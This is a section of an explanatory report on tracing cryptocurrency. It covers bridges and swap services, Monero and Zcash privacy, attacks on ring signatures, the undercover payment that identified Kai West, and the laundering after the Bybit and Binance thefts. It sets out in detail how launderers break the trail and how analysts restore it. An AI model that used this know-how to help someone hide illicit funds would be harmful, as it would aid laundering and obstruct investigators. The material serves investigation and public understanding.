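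In 2023, FinCEN proposed a rule that would have required exchanges to report transactions they suspected of involving a mixer and a foreign connection. The rule was meant to fight ransomware, according to *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026). FinCEN withdrew it on October 5, 2026, together with its proposal on self-held wallets. Contact with a mixer can still be one reason an exchange files a suspicious activity report.

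## Bridges and swaps between blockchains

An investigator can also lose the trail when value moves from one blockchain to another. Suppose the payer in the invented case holds ether and the worker wants bitcoin. Ether exists only on Ethereum's ledger, so the payer can't send it to a Bitcoin address. A service takes the payer's ether and pays the worker from bitcoin it already holds. The deposit appears only on Ethereum's ledger and the payout only on Bitcoin's, so the investigator has to work out which deposit led to which payout.

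### How value changes chains

A bridge takes in value on one blockchain and releases it on another. In a lock-and-release bridge, a program on the first blockchain locks the customer's tokens. The bridge's computers detect the deposit and send a signed message to a program on the second blockchain. That program either pays the recipient from tokens it holds, minus a fee, or creates new tokens that represent the locked ones.

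To move the stablecoin USDC between blockchains, its issuer, Circle, destroys tokens on one and creates the same number on the other. Some bridges rely on independent traders who pay the recipient from their own funds, so the payout doesn't come from the bridge's address (Dou, Che and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneous Cross-Chain Transaction Tracing for Solana Bridges via Candidate-Set Selective Decision*).

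THORChain is a network of independently run computers that controls pools of several cryptocurrencies. To swap ether for bitcoin, a customer deposits ether with a short note (a memo) specifying bitcoin and the address that should receive it. The network then sends bitcoin from its pool to that address.

An instant swap service is usually a company. The customer tells it where to send the new currency, and the company provides a deposit address and an exchange rate. It pays from its own funds, often within minutes. In *From Tweet to Theft* (2024), researchers followed 40 stolen ether through an address that they first took for a stopover on the way to a Binance customer's account. The address belonged to the swap service SimpleSwap, which kept its customers' pooled deposits at Binance, so the researchers could no longer tell which of the funds came from the thief.

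| Service | On the first ledger | On the second ledger | Public link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-and-release bridge | Deposit into the bridge's program | Payout by the bridge's program | Often an identifier in both programs' event records |
| THORChain | Deposit with a memo naming the payout address | Payout from the network's pool | The payout carries the deposit's identifier |
| Instant swap service | Ordinary transfer to a deposit address | Ordinary transfer from the service | Usually none, but the company can match them |

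All three let the payer name the worker's address as the destination, so a single step can both change chains and pay the bribe. This creates the same problem as mixers do. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of cross-chain matching, that rules which assume the same person owns the addresses on both chains fail when the recipient is someone else.

### When the ledger contains the link

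Before matching anything, the investigator has to recognise that a transfer went into a bridge. Lists of known bridge addresses help, but new bridges keep appearing. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* tests software for this step on 8,533 deposits into 28 bridges, mixed with a similar number of other transactions. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier program, trained on four bridges, that had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.95 out of 1 on six bridges not in its training data.

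If the bridge writes an identifier on both ledgers, the rest is fairly simple. Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Opacity*, go through a THORChain swap from ether to bitcoin:

1. The memo on the Ethereum deposit contains the letter "b", for Bitcoin, and the Bitcoin address that will receive the money.
2. The investigator looks for payments to that address after the deposit.
3. The real payout carries a note with the deposit's transaction hash, a string that identifies one transaction.
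4. If the hashes match, the investigator has confirmed the link, however many other payouts had the same amount.

This also works in reverse. Someone examining the worker's bitcoin could read the hash in the payout and go straight to the payer's deposit.

Lin and colleagues surveyed 131 bridges and found that only 22 (16.79 percent) offered a dependable public tool for looking up the payout for a deposit. Transfers through the other 109 may still be traceable, because the ledgers themselves may contain identifiers. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier study that found usable identifiers on ten of 13 bridges. Using other clues for the remaining three, it matched 99.8 percent of about 80 million transactions.

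The bridges' own tools are also less reliable than the ledgers. Lin and colleagues looked up 1,988 transfers from the blockchain Solana to Ethereum with the bridge Orbiter's tool, which returned results for only 132. Another bridge, Multichain, closed in July 2023, and its lookup service went offline. Lin and colleagues still reconstructed 1,924 of its transfers from public records, including one that paid out 144 days after the deposit.

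The evidence a transfer leaves can depend on its direction, even on a single bridge. Across the bridges they tested, Lin and colleagues could recover a firm identifier for 97 percent of transfers from Ethereum to Solana but only 55 percent of transfers from Solana to Ethereum.

### When only the amount, fee and time remain

Without an identifier linking a deposit to its payout, the investigator looks for payouts that match the deposit's amount and timing. Suppose someone deposits 10.00 units with a bridge at 14:00. The bridge charges between 0.1 and 0.5 percent and normally pays out within ten minutes, so the payout should be between 9.95 and 9.99 units and arrive by 14:10. Few of the bridge's customers move this much, and the investigator finds six payouts of roughly the right size.

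| Payout | Time | Amount | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 13:58 | 9.97 | No, it came before the deposit |
| Q | 14:02 | 9.98 | Yes |
| R | 14:04 | 9.60 | No, the fee would be 4 percent |
| S | 14:05 | 9.96 | Yes |
| T | 14:09 | 9.99 | Yes |
| U | 14:16 | 9.97 | No, it came too late |

Q, S and T remain. Other deposits can narrow the list further. If another customer deposited 9.99 units at 14:03, that customer's payout should be between about 9.94 and 9.98 and come after 14:03. Only S fits, which leaves Q and T for the original deposit.

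Suppose the deposit was 1.00 unit, a sum that many customers send. If 40 of them sent it at about the same time, about 40 payouts would fall between 0.995 and 0.999, and the investigator would have a 1 in 40 chance of picking the right one. Elimination would hardly help, because each of the 40 deposits would fit most of the same payouts.

The limits in this example are simpler than real ones. If the payout is in a different currency, the investigator must also allow for exchange-rate changes. Delays also vary. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of transfers between Ethereum and the blockchain Polygon in which the best time window was about 24 minutes for deposits. For withdrawals it was 6.4 days, because customers had to claim their money themselves and could do so at any time. The study matched more than 93 percent of deposits but only 68 percent of withdrawals of ordinary tokens. *CONNECTOR*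 (2024) describes a practical way to set the window by widening it until few new matches appear.

In *LOCARD*, Yu and Knottenbelt (2026) tested how well an investigator who starts from the payout, as in a bribery case, can find the matching deposit by comparing amounts and times. They used 1,200 fairly large THORChain swaps from 2025 and checked the answers against the network's own records. For bitcoin swapped from ether, the correct deposit ranked first in 4 percent of cases, in the top ten in 43 percent, and in the top 50 in 93 percent. For ether swapped from Dogecoin, it ranked first in 62 percent. An AI agent built on GPT-4o did no better than a fixed script that followed the same rules.

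Lin and colleagues used THORChain's identifiers to match about 93 percent of its swaps correctly. They worked forward from deposits and used a different sample, but most of the gap presumably comes from the identifiers. They also added fake payouts with identical amounts to test the two kinds of evidence. The fakes did not affect any match that relied on an identifier. For transfers from Ethereum to Solana without an identifier, the share of correct matches fell from 96 to 10 percent with 16 fakes.

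Investigators can combine several uncertain links into a more reliable one. Yu and Knottenbelt took five bitcoin payouts from the laundering that followed the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit and listed the possible deposits for each. All five lists led back to the same Ethereum address. This method resembles the intersection attack on mixers and has a similar weakness, because a busy exchange's address could also appear behind many unrelated deposits. It also requires more than one payment.

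### What automatic matching has achieved

Much of this work began with ShapeShift, an instant swap service that for years required no account. In *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers*, Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2018) downloaded its public list of recent trades every five seconds for almost thirteen months and collected 2.8 million swaps. They searched eight blockchains for deposits that matched the swaps in amount and time. They could then look up a deposit on ShapeShift's website to confirm it and identify the payout. On average across the eight currencies, they found both sides of 81.91 percent of swaps. Accuracy fell significantly when they tried to find the payouts without this lookup.

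They also identified 95,547 probable round trips, in which someone swapped into a second currency and soon swapped back. Matching the two swaps links the sender to the recipient on the original ledger, even though the funds left that ledger in between.

This success depended on ShapeShift publishing its customers' trades. Zheng and colleagues report that addresses linked to phishing and hacking made their last ShapeShift trades the day before mandatory identity checks took effect. The researchers found no usable public dataset for testing newer methods on such swap services.

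Most later studies are about bridges. *Track and Trace* (2025) uses a neural network to learn which details of a deposit reappear in its payout. *ConneX* (Liang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to pick out the fields that seem to hold details such as the recipient and amount, then checks the model's choices against the actual transactions. The table gives precision (the share of proposed links that were correct) and recall (the share of real links that the method found).

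| Study | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousaf and colleagues | 2.8 million ShapeShift swaps | Not reported | 81.91%, with ShapeShift's help |
| *CONNECTOR* | About 24,400 bridge transfers | Not reported | More than 92% matched |
| *Track and Trace* | 29,289 transfers over 12 bridges | 92.31% | 91.51% |
| Liang, Duan and colleagues | About 504,000 transactions on five bridges | 99.57% | 95.45% |
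| Dou and colleagues | 360 transfers to Solana over four bridges | 99.46% | 96.84% |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different bridges and counted success differently. The result from Dou and colleagues, for example, assumes that the correct payout is among the candidates. In practice it may be missing because the transfer failed or the data are incomplete, and a program that always picks the best candidate will then produce a false link. Dou and colleagues tested this by removing the correct payout from half of their cases. Their own program, which can decline to answer, still had an F1 score of 0.94, while their adapted version of ConneX fell to 0.69.

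Liang, Duan and colleagues also tried simpler approaches. Pairing deposits and payouts in the order they occurred was almost always wrong. A language model that chose the payouts by itself found 98 percent of the real links, but only 55 percent of its answers were correct. An investigator could use these answers as leads but would need to check each one.

The direction of tracing also matters for a bribe, because the investigation may start with the worker. *Track and Trace* reports a recall of 94.64 percent from deposit to payout but 89.13 percent from payout to deposit. Errors also accumulate when money changes chains repeatedly. If a method finds 95 percent of links and its misses are independent, it will recover a full path across three bridges about 86 percent of the time.

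The larger problem is that researchers can only measure a method's accuracy where they know the correct answers, which usually come from a bridge's own records. The bridges they test are therefore probably easier to trace than those that publish nothing. The records also contain errors. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison of four bridges' records with the ledgers, which found 9,956 transactions with different amounts and 308 failed transactions that the bridges had marked as successful.

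### How much illicit money changes chains

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Elliptic, which sells tracing software and so has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Zheng and colleagues, Elliptic put the total of "illicit and high-risk" funds at more than $21.8 billion in 2025. That category is broader than proven crime, and the total also includes decentralised exchanges, where people may swap tokens without leaving a blockchain.

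Comparing this with the $12 billion or more that crosses between chains each month would not give a crime rate, because the two figures cover different services and periods. Money that passes through several services may also count more than once, a problem Elliptic acknowledged in November 2026 when estimating how much of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance had gone through THORChain.

### Whether decentralised networks should block addresses

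On October 31, 2026, two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of the attacker's addresses and asked crypto services to block them. The request included the operators of THORChain's computers. AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) quotes Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, who called the move "pretty extraordinary". THORChain says on its website that it does not "censor" transactions or check customers' identities.

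Whether a decentralised service can block an address depends on how the service works. Nobody can change the Tornado Cash contracts, so nobody can add a blocklist to them. THORChain sends each payout from funds its network controls, so enough of its operators acting together could presumably stop one, though a single operator refusing alone might achieve little. Circle's transfers between chains need the company's approval, so Circle can refuse them on its own.

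THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford has defended the network by saying that 98 percent of its trading was for people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would go elsewhere if it shut down. The first point is a reasonable argument against closing THORChain, but a weak one against blocking a list of stolen funds, which would affect almost none of those customers. The second may be true, but moving elsewhere could still slow launderers down and cost them money. THORChain also benefits from the traffic, earning up to $1 million in fees from the Binance funds, according to a TRM Labs estimate cited by AsiaOne.

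A better objection is that somebody has to decide which addresses go on the list. The FBI's list concerned one enormous theft, but a network that accepts it may find it harder to refuse a government that wants to block a dissident's donations. Addresses can also be flagged by mistake, and a network that no company runs may have no one to hear an appeal. Operators could limit these risks by accepting only court orders or lists that several independent parties have checked, though the delay would give thieves more time to move the money.

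Blocking could also make some investigations harder. THORChain records the link between deposit and payout on the public ledger, while a typical swap service keeps it private. If launderers switched to a typical service, police might need its records before they could follow the money. For a theft of this size, stopping the funds is probably worth that added difficulty. A blocklist would do little to stop a bribe from an unflagged payer, but THORChain's public link could later help an investigator trace it.

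## Privacy coins

A swap service can also pay out in a privacy coin, a cryptocurrency whose ledger hides senders, receivers or amounts. Monero, the best-known one, hides all three to some degree. People who know about tracing often ask to be paid in it, as the US Navy engineer Jonathan Toebbe did when he offered to sell submarine secrets.

### How Monero hides a payment

In the invented case, the payer might send the worker $5,000 in Monero. According to the Monero Project (2025), one technology makes it harder to link a payment to the sender's internet connection, and three others protect the information recorded on the ledger.

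The worker gives the payer an address made of two public keys, *A = aG* and *B = bG*, where *a* and *b* are the worker's secret numbers and *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. This address never appears on the ledger, because the payer's wallet uses it to compute a one-time address for the payment. The wallet picks a random number *r*, publishes *R = rG*, and sends the money to *P = H(rA)G + B*, where *H* is a hash function. The worker's wallet checks each new transaction by computing *H(aR)G + B*. Since *aR* equals *rA*, the result matches *P* only if the payment is for the worker. An outsider who knows neither *a* nor *r* cannot connect *P* to the worker's address.

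The amount appears as a commitment, a number that fixes the amount without revealing it. Commitments can be added and subtracted like the amounts themselves. If the payer spends a coin of 30 units, sends 25 to the worker, keeps 4.99 in change and pays a fee of 0.01, the network can check that the payment, change and fee add up to the coin spent without learning any amount except the fee. A separate proof rules out negative amounts, which would let people create money from nothing.

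Ring signatures hide which coin the payer spent. The wallet lists the real coin with 15 decoys, which are other coins already on the ledger, and the signature proves that the signer controls one of the 16. The signature also includes a tag that is always the same for a given coin, so the network can reject a second attempt to spend it.

With no other evidence, an investigator has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the right coin. Each of those 16 coins came from an earlier transaction with at least one ring of its own, so going back another step gives at least 256 possible paths. The common-input heuristic is little help because the ledger does not show which coins were really spent together. For the same reason, exposure scores are little help, since nobody can calculate what share of a payment came from a flagged source.

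### Zcash's shielded pool

Zcash makes this kind of privacy optional. Its transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's, while its shielded addresses hold coins in a pool for which the ledger stores only commitments and encrypted details. To spend a shielded coin, the sender uses a zero-knowledge proof, as in Tornado Cash, to show that the coin exists and is unspent. The spent coin could be almost any that has entered the pool, so investigators have no short list of decoys to examine.

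| Payment | What the ledger shows of the sender | Of the recipient | Of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Address | Address | Exact sum |
| Monero | 16 possible coins for each one spent | One-time address | Nothing |
| Zcash, into the pool | Address | Nothing | Exact sum |
| Zcash, within the pool | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zcash, out of the pool | Nothing | Address | Exact sum |

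Money is visible when it enters or leaves the pool, so analysts can match deposits with withdrawals by amount and time, as they do on bridges. In a 2018 study of Zcash, Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues used simple rules of this kind, along with the habits of miners and the currency's founders, to shrink the pool's overall anonymity set by about 69 percent. Huseynov and colleagues cite another study, which found that founders and miners withdrew money in recognisable, regular patterns. Once analysts have traced those withdrawals to founders and miners, fewer deposits remain that could have funded the others.

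The 69 percent figure comes from Zcash's early years, when miners and founders accounted for much of the pool's traffic, so it is weak evidence about an ordinary user today.

### Attacks on Monero's rings

Early Monero users could choose to have no decoys, which also exposed people who did use them. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (2018) explains the elimination method. If one ring contains only coin P, a second contains P and Q, and a third contains P, Q and S, then the first must have spent P, the second Q and the third S. Elimination can work even when analysts cannot solve any single ring. If two rings both contain only coins T and U, each coin was spent in one of them, so both must be decoys in any other ring.

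Malte Möser and colleagues applied this method to Monero's first three years in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2018). They could deduce the real coin for about 62 percent of inputs with at least one decoy. They also estimated that guessing the newest coin in the ring would be right 80 percent of the time, because people tended to spend coins soon after receiving them, while the software often chose much older decoys.

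Monero's developers then made decoys compulsory and changed how the software picks them. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* checked the effect using two ledgers that had split off from Monero's. If someone spent the same coin on two of the three ledgers, the same tag appeared on both, so the real coin had to be in both rings. This identified the real coin in only a small number of rings, but that was enough to test the older rules on newer transactions. The rules did not do significantly better than random guessing.

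Software mistakes have occasionally helped investigators since then. One bug kept wallets from choosing the youngest spendable coins as decoys, so any such coin in a ring was probably the one being spent. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) examines bugs like this using the "effective ring size", the number of candidates left after analysts rule out some decoys. If they rule out six of the 16 coins, the effective ring size is ten.

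Unusual transaction settings can also help investigators. Monero has long let users lock a payment until a chosen time, and Berman (2026) writes in *Deprecating Monero's Custom Transaction Unlock Time* that these transactions "stick out in the chain like a sore thumb". The network's computers no longer relay new ones.

The most important recent attack uses the ages of the coins. Monero still chooses decoys according to spending habits from its first three years, and those habits have changed. Researchers have estimated how old coins are when people spend them. For each coin in a ring, an investigator can divide the chance that a real payment would use a coin of that age by the chance that the software would pick one as a decoy. The coin with the highest ratio is the best guess for the one actually spent.

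As a made-up example, suppose 30 percent of real payments use coins less than a day old, but only 10 percent of decoys are that young. A young coin then has a ratio of 30/10, or 3, and an older one has a ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78. In a ring with one young coin and 15 older ones, the young coin has about a 20 percent chance of being real, and each of the others has about a 5 percent chance.

According to the Monero Project, the best guess based on estimated spending habits is right once in 4.2 times on average. That is far better than 1 in 16, but most guesses are still wrong, and the investigator usually doesn't learn which were right. If the errors are independent, the chance of following a payment correctly falls to about 1 in 18 over two steps and 1 in 74 over three. Such a guess could help an investigator decide which lead to check first, but it could not by itself show that a particular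 person paid the worker.

Rings reveal more when the investigator already knows about payments at both ends. *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development* (Parker, 2024) lists this "EAE attack" among the weaknesses of rings. Suppose police use Monero to buy something from a suspect, so they know which coin the suspect received. The suspect later makes a deposit at an exchange, and the deposit's ring includes that coin. If wallets chose decoys evenly from 100,000 recent coins, an unrelated ring would include it by chance about 0.015 percent of the time. A match would therefore be strong evidence against someone the police already suspected. But if they searched 10,000 strangers' deposits for the coin, they should expect one or two matches by chance.

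Other researchers have attacked the network that carries the transactions. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Monero nodes (the computers that pass transactions along) that connect through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Such a node first sends its own transactions to two others. An attacker who occupies both connections can recognise which transactions started at the node and then try to locate it. Experiments on the live networks succeeded, but the method does not reveal the amount or the recipient. It also requires watching the node when it sends the transaction, so police who first heard of a bribe six months later could use it only if somebody had kept the data.

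*ART* (2025) considers the recent attacks on rings limited, because they usually need strict conditions and a lot of computing power. It proposes looking for patterns of criminal behaviour on the ledger instead of trying to solve each ring.

### The planned replacement for rings

Monero's developers plan to replace rings with full-chain membership proofs, which show that the spent coin is somewhere on the ledger without listing any decoys. According to Parker, this would increase the number of candidates for each coin spent from 16 to 100 million. Investigators could no longer compare the coins in a ring by age or eliminate them one at a time. They also couldn't use the method for payments known at both ends, because it depends on the ring.

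The change has no launch date. Ergin's *Monero launches FCMP++ stressnet as ADA prepares hard fork* reports that the developers started a second public test network in May 2026. In *FCMP++ Integration Audit* (2026), j-berman asked for 500 Monero, then worth about $150,000, to pay for outside reviews of the code in three phases. EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* (2026) reported on October 20 that the new system was not yet active on the main network.

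The upgrade would not remove the rings already on the ledger. If the payer sent the bribe before the upgrade took effect, investigators could still use any better attack on rings that researchers found later. The upgrade also would not stop police from reading a seized phone or asking an exchange for records.

### Claims to have traced Monero

In 2020, the analysis firm CipherTrace announced a Monero tracing tool it had developed for the US Department of Homeland Security. It described the results as probabilities. That year, the IRS also offered Chainalysis and Integra FEC up to $625,000 each to work on the same problem. Neither effort appears to have produced a public accuracy test like the one Lubbertsen and colleagues carried out for Bitcoin, so it is hard to know how much the tools improve on the published attacks.

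According to a Chainalysis presentation that leaked in 2024, the company ran its own Monero nodes and recorded the IP addresses of wallets that connected to them. It could use this network evidence to narrow down the candidates on the ledger, but could collect it only from people who happened to use its nodes.

Finnish police made the best-known claim of tracing Monero, in the case of Julius Kivimäki, who was convicted in 2024 of hacking a psychotherapy company and blackmailing its patients. Police sent the blackmailer a small bitcoin payment. They said he exchanged it for Monero, and that they followed the money to the exchange Binance, where he turned it back into bitcoin. They kept their method secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much they learned from the Monero ledger. They may have matched amounts and times, as investigators do with swap services, since they knew about the bitcoin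 going in and had evidence of the Monero arriving at Binance.

Japanese police also credited an analysis of Monero transactions when they arrested 18 people over credit card fraud in 2024. Press reports did not explain how the analysis worked or what other evidence police had used to identify the suspects.

Investigators who seize a device may not need to break Monero's privacy. *Advanced Monero wallet forensics* (Lee, 2025) shows how the wallet program stores its keys in a device's memory. The secret view key, *a* in the earlier formula, lets investigators find every payment the worker has received and read the amounts. With the secret spend key, *b*, they can also see which coins the worker has spent. But neither key identifies the sender. Police who seized the worker's phone might learn when the bribe arrived and how large it was, but to trace the payer they would still have to work out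 which of the 16 coins in the ring was actually spent.

### The $250 payment to Kai West

Investigators can sometimes get around Monero by dealing directly with the suspect. A forum user called IntelBroker sold stolen company data and asked for payment in Monero. The FBI says he was Kai West, a British man. In March 2023, an undercover officer paid him about $1,000 in Monero for health insurance data on 56,415 people. The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2025 criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Kai West*, does not use that payment to identify him.

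It relies on a smaller purchase made two months earlier. IntelBroker had offered an access key for $250 in Monero, and another undercover officer asked to pay in bitcoin instead. IntelBroker agreed and sent a Bitcoin address. The key turned out to be one that anybody could get by registering with the victim, but the address already had a history:

1. It had about four earlier transactions. In the first, on October 12, 2022, it received 0.00036551 bitcoin, worth about $7 at the time, from a second wallet.
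2. An account at Ramp had created that second wallet the same day. The complaint calls Ramp an online bank, while DL News describes it as a service for converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency.
3. The Ramp account was linked to a British provisional driving licence in the name of Kai Logan West.
4. The same licence and email address were linked to a Coinbase account registered to "Kyle Northern", which the FBI considers another of his aliases.

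Agents identified West without tracing the $250 itself. The payment gave them a starting address, and they traced backward from it to money that had arrived three months before the sale. They got his name from identity checks he had gone through himself.

On the day the address received its first coins, they were all sent to an exchange, apparently to the account of a person in another European country. The agent investigated that person too, but concluded that West controlled the address. Much of the other evidence did not involve cryptocurrency. A Microsoft account registered to West's email address had been used from the same two IP addresses as one of the hacks. West's email account was also once used to watch a music video on YouTube at 13:14, and IntelBroker posted the same video on the forum at 13:15.

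French police arrested West in February 2025, and he was awaiting extradition that June, according to The Block's *FBI's undercover $250 Bitcoin payment helps take down alleged serial corporate hacker* (2025). The complaint does not specify when agents learned his name, but it alleges that he sold stolen data until the month of his arrest, two years after the undercover purchase.

Police could use this method against someone who is still recruiting insiders to bribe. An officer could pose as a worker willing to sell access, or a real worker who had received an offer could let the police take over the conversation. The method would not uncover a bribe that two willing people had already completed in private.

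### Delistings and the European ban

Many exchanges have stopped handling Monero. Binance ended trading in February 2024, and Kraken did so for customers in the European Economic Area that October. More than 73 exchanges had dropped it by the end of 2025, according to the community website Monero.how. KuCoin, which had already closed Monero deposits, scheduled trading to end on November 30, 2026, and withdrawals on December 31, according to EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30* (2026). Another large exchange, MEXC, had announced shortly before that it would delist Monero, as RBC reported in *Анонимная криптовалюта Monero потеряла 13% на делистинге с крупной биржи*.

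From July 10, 2027, European Union Regulation 2024/1624 will bar banks and cryptocurrency service providers from keeping accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins". In practice, regulated exchanges in the EU will have to stop supporting Monero and shielded Zcash. The regulation does not forbid people from owning these coins or sending them from their own wallets.

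These measures can both help and hinder investigators. A worker paid in Monero will find it harder to sell at a regulated exchange and may first have to swap it for another currency. The exchange might then recognise that the deposit came from a swap service and ask about it. But if the exchange had accepted Monero, it would have had the worker's name and the exact amount in the same record. Police may instead have to question the swap service too, and may learn less because some of these services collect no names.

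Police usually have to build a Monero case from records of money entering and leaving the currency. If they already suspect the worker, they can learn from the exchange when the money arrived and from the worker's phone when the bribe was paid and how large it was. For a $5,000 bribe, they can then ask swap services who bought about that much Monero shortly before the payment. The list could miss a payer who bought the Monero earlier, and police would still need a message or a second payment to identify the payer among the buyers, as they would with a mixer's depositors.

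## North Korean thefts: what tracing achieved at the largest scale

Investigators of a large exchange theft have almost everything they would lack in a bribery case. The exchange knows which of its addresses lost money, the ledger shows where the money went next, and analysts around the world start watching within hours. US authorities blame North Korea for two such thefts, from Bybit in 2025 and Binance in 2026. Both are good tests of what tracing can achieve under the best conditions.

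### Bybit, February 2025

On February 21, 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens from Bybit, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack*. The website COIN360 reports that the money left in two transactions, so investigators had an unusually clear starting point. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) says the FBI quickly blamed North Korea.

The thieves spread the ether over many addresses and then swapped most of it for bitcoin, mainly through THORChain. This took them about ten days. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published running totals of what had happened to the money:

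| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| March 20 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| April 21 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The untraceable share fell in March, which suggests that analysts found some of the money again, but it then rose sharply. Zhou said in April that most of the untraceable money had gone into mixers and then through bridges to brokers and person-to-person trading platforms. He put the total at $1.4 billion, of which about $960 million was still traceable, $390 million was untraceable and $54 million was frozen.

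Some of the lost money may become traceable. In early March, Zhou counted about 16 percent of the total as lost in eXch, an instant swap service. German police seized eXch's servers and eight terabytes of data at the end of April. If the data include records of individual swaps, investigators may be able to match deposits with payouts that they could not match from the ledgers alone.

"Traceable" means that analysts can identify the addresses holding the money, even if nobody can take it back. News reports often use "laundered" as if it meant untraceable. COIN360 cites the security firm CertiK's estimate that thieves laundered 86 percent of the funds in "one major case" within a month. That case may well be Bybit, because Zhou reported on March 20 that the thieves had converted 86.29 percent of the money into bitcoin. On the same day, he counted almost 89 percent as traceable. So a report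 that funds were "laundered" may mean only that the thieves converted them.

### Binance, October 2026

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the attacker spent about 37 hours preparing for the Binance theft on public blockchains. The attacker funded a wallet with small withdrawals from the mixer Tornado Cash and rehearsed on their own wallets, the last time about four hours before the attack. Anyone could have looked up these transactions, but each rehearsal moved only a few dollars, and the purpose of the transactions became clear only after the theft.

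The theft began at 20:05 UTC on October 29. About $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance's own systems signed the payments, so on the ledger they were valid withdrawals. Donnelly notes that one transfer of 28,000 ether went out between small payments to customers. Another transaction, of about $2.53 billion, was much easier to notice.

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep. Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

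TRM Labs blamed North Korea in a post dated the day of the theft, *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*. Elliptic and Chainalysis had done the same by the following afternoon. The FBI also blamed North Korea on October 31 and published a list of the attacker's addresses. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI expected the thieves to use decentralised finance platforms and instant swap services next.

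By then the thieves were moving the money faster than people could review it. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 addresses on 11 blockchains in the first few days. The money reached a new address every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the thieves were probably using automation with human oversight rather than an AI agent.

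This speed weakens the screening that exchanges rely on. Elliptic warned that an address with a clean record could receive stolen money hours after an exchange had checked it. A published list of addresses goes out of date as soon as the thieves move the money to new ones, so analysts have to keep following the money and sending exchanges the new addresses.

The thieves began using coinjoins heavily about three weeks after the theft. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that Elliptic had traced at least $149 million into coinjoins since November 1, about 90 percent of it in the latest four days. AsiaOne reported that the total had reached $342 million by November 27. Someone using the pseudonym Kruw coordinated most of the coinjoin service involved. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain.

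These two sums may overlap, because the thieves could have used THORChain to get bitcoin and then put it into a coinjoin. Even without any overlap, they would total only about 27 percent of the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody had frozen. The Bybit thieves had converted most of their money much sooner.

Elliptic could measure what went into the coinjoins because the ledger shows the deposits. Identifying the thieves' coins among those that come out is harder, although the size of the theft should help. Someone who puts hundreds of millions of dollars into a coinjoin service probably supplies much of the money in it, so there are fewer of other people's coins to mistake for the stolen ones.

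The thieves still have to turn the coins into something they can spend. Elliptic expects them to need other services, such as brokers who trade large sums privately. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said the laundering could take months or even years.

### How analysts attribute a theft to a state

Because the ledger doesn't name states or people, analysts attribute a theft to North Korea by connecting it to earlier thefts, and they support those connections with evidence from outside the ledger.

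Reused addresses are the simplest connection between thefts. Elliptic linked one of the addresses that received money from the Binance theft to the theft of about $388 million from the exchange Bitget a month earlier (White, 2026, *It’s always North Korea*). TRM Labs had found similar overlaps after the Bybit theft, according to The Record's *North Korea’s Lazarus hackers behind $1.4 billion crypto theft from Bybit*.

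Tracing can also link two thefts when the stolen money is later combined at an address that wasn't used in either. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous independent investigator, found that the Bybit thieves had combined some of the money they stole with funds stolen from another exchange, Phemex, the month before. If the same person controls both sums, the same thieves probably robbed both exchanges.

Habits provide weaker clues. According to White, North Korean hackers have recognisable ways of funding their wallets, making test transactions and laundering what they steal. But they keep changing these methods, and other thieves can learn them.

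Analysts also use evidence from outside the ledger, such as malware, servers and messages. TRM Labs said it had "high confidence" in its attribution, based on "robust on and off-chain intelligence" (Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026)). Firms and police often keep such evidence private, so outsiders have to trust their judgement.

All of these connections depend on correct attribution of the earlier thefts. If Elliptic is right about the shared address, the Binance thieves were linked to the Bitget theft, but this points to North Korea only if North Korea was behind that theft.

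The thieves may not launder the money themselves, which further complicates tracing. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that the group responsible, which the FBI calls TraderTraitor, quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. People who think they are watching North Koreans move the money are then "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work".

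If Barnhart is right, analysts should give less weight to connections that appear late in the laundering, because a broker who handles the proceeds of two thefts may have two unrelated clients. Connections from before or during the theft, such as the source of the attacker's first funds, are better evidence about the thief.

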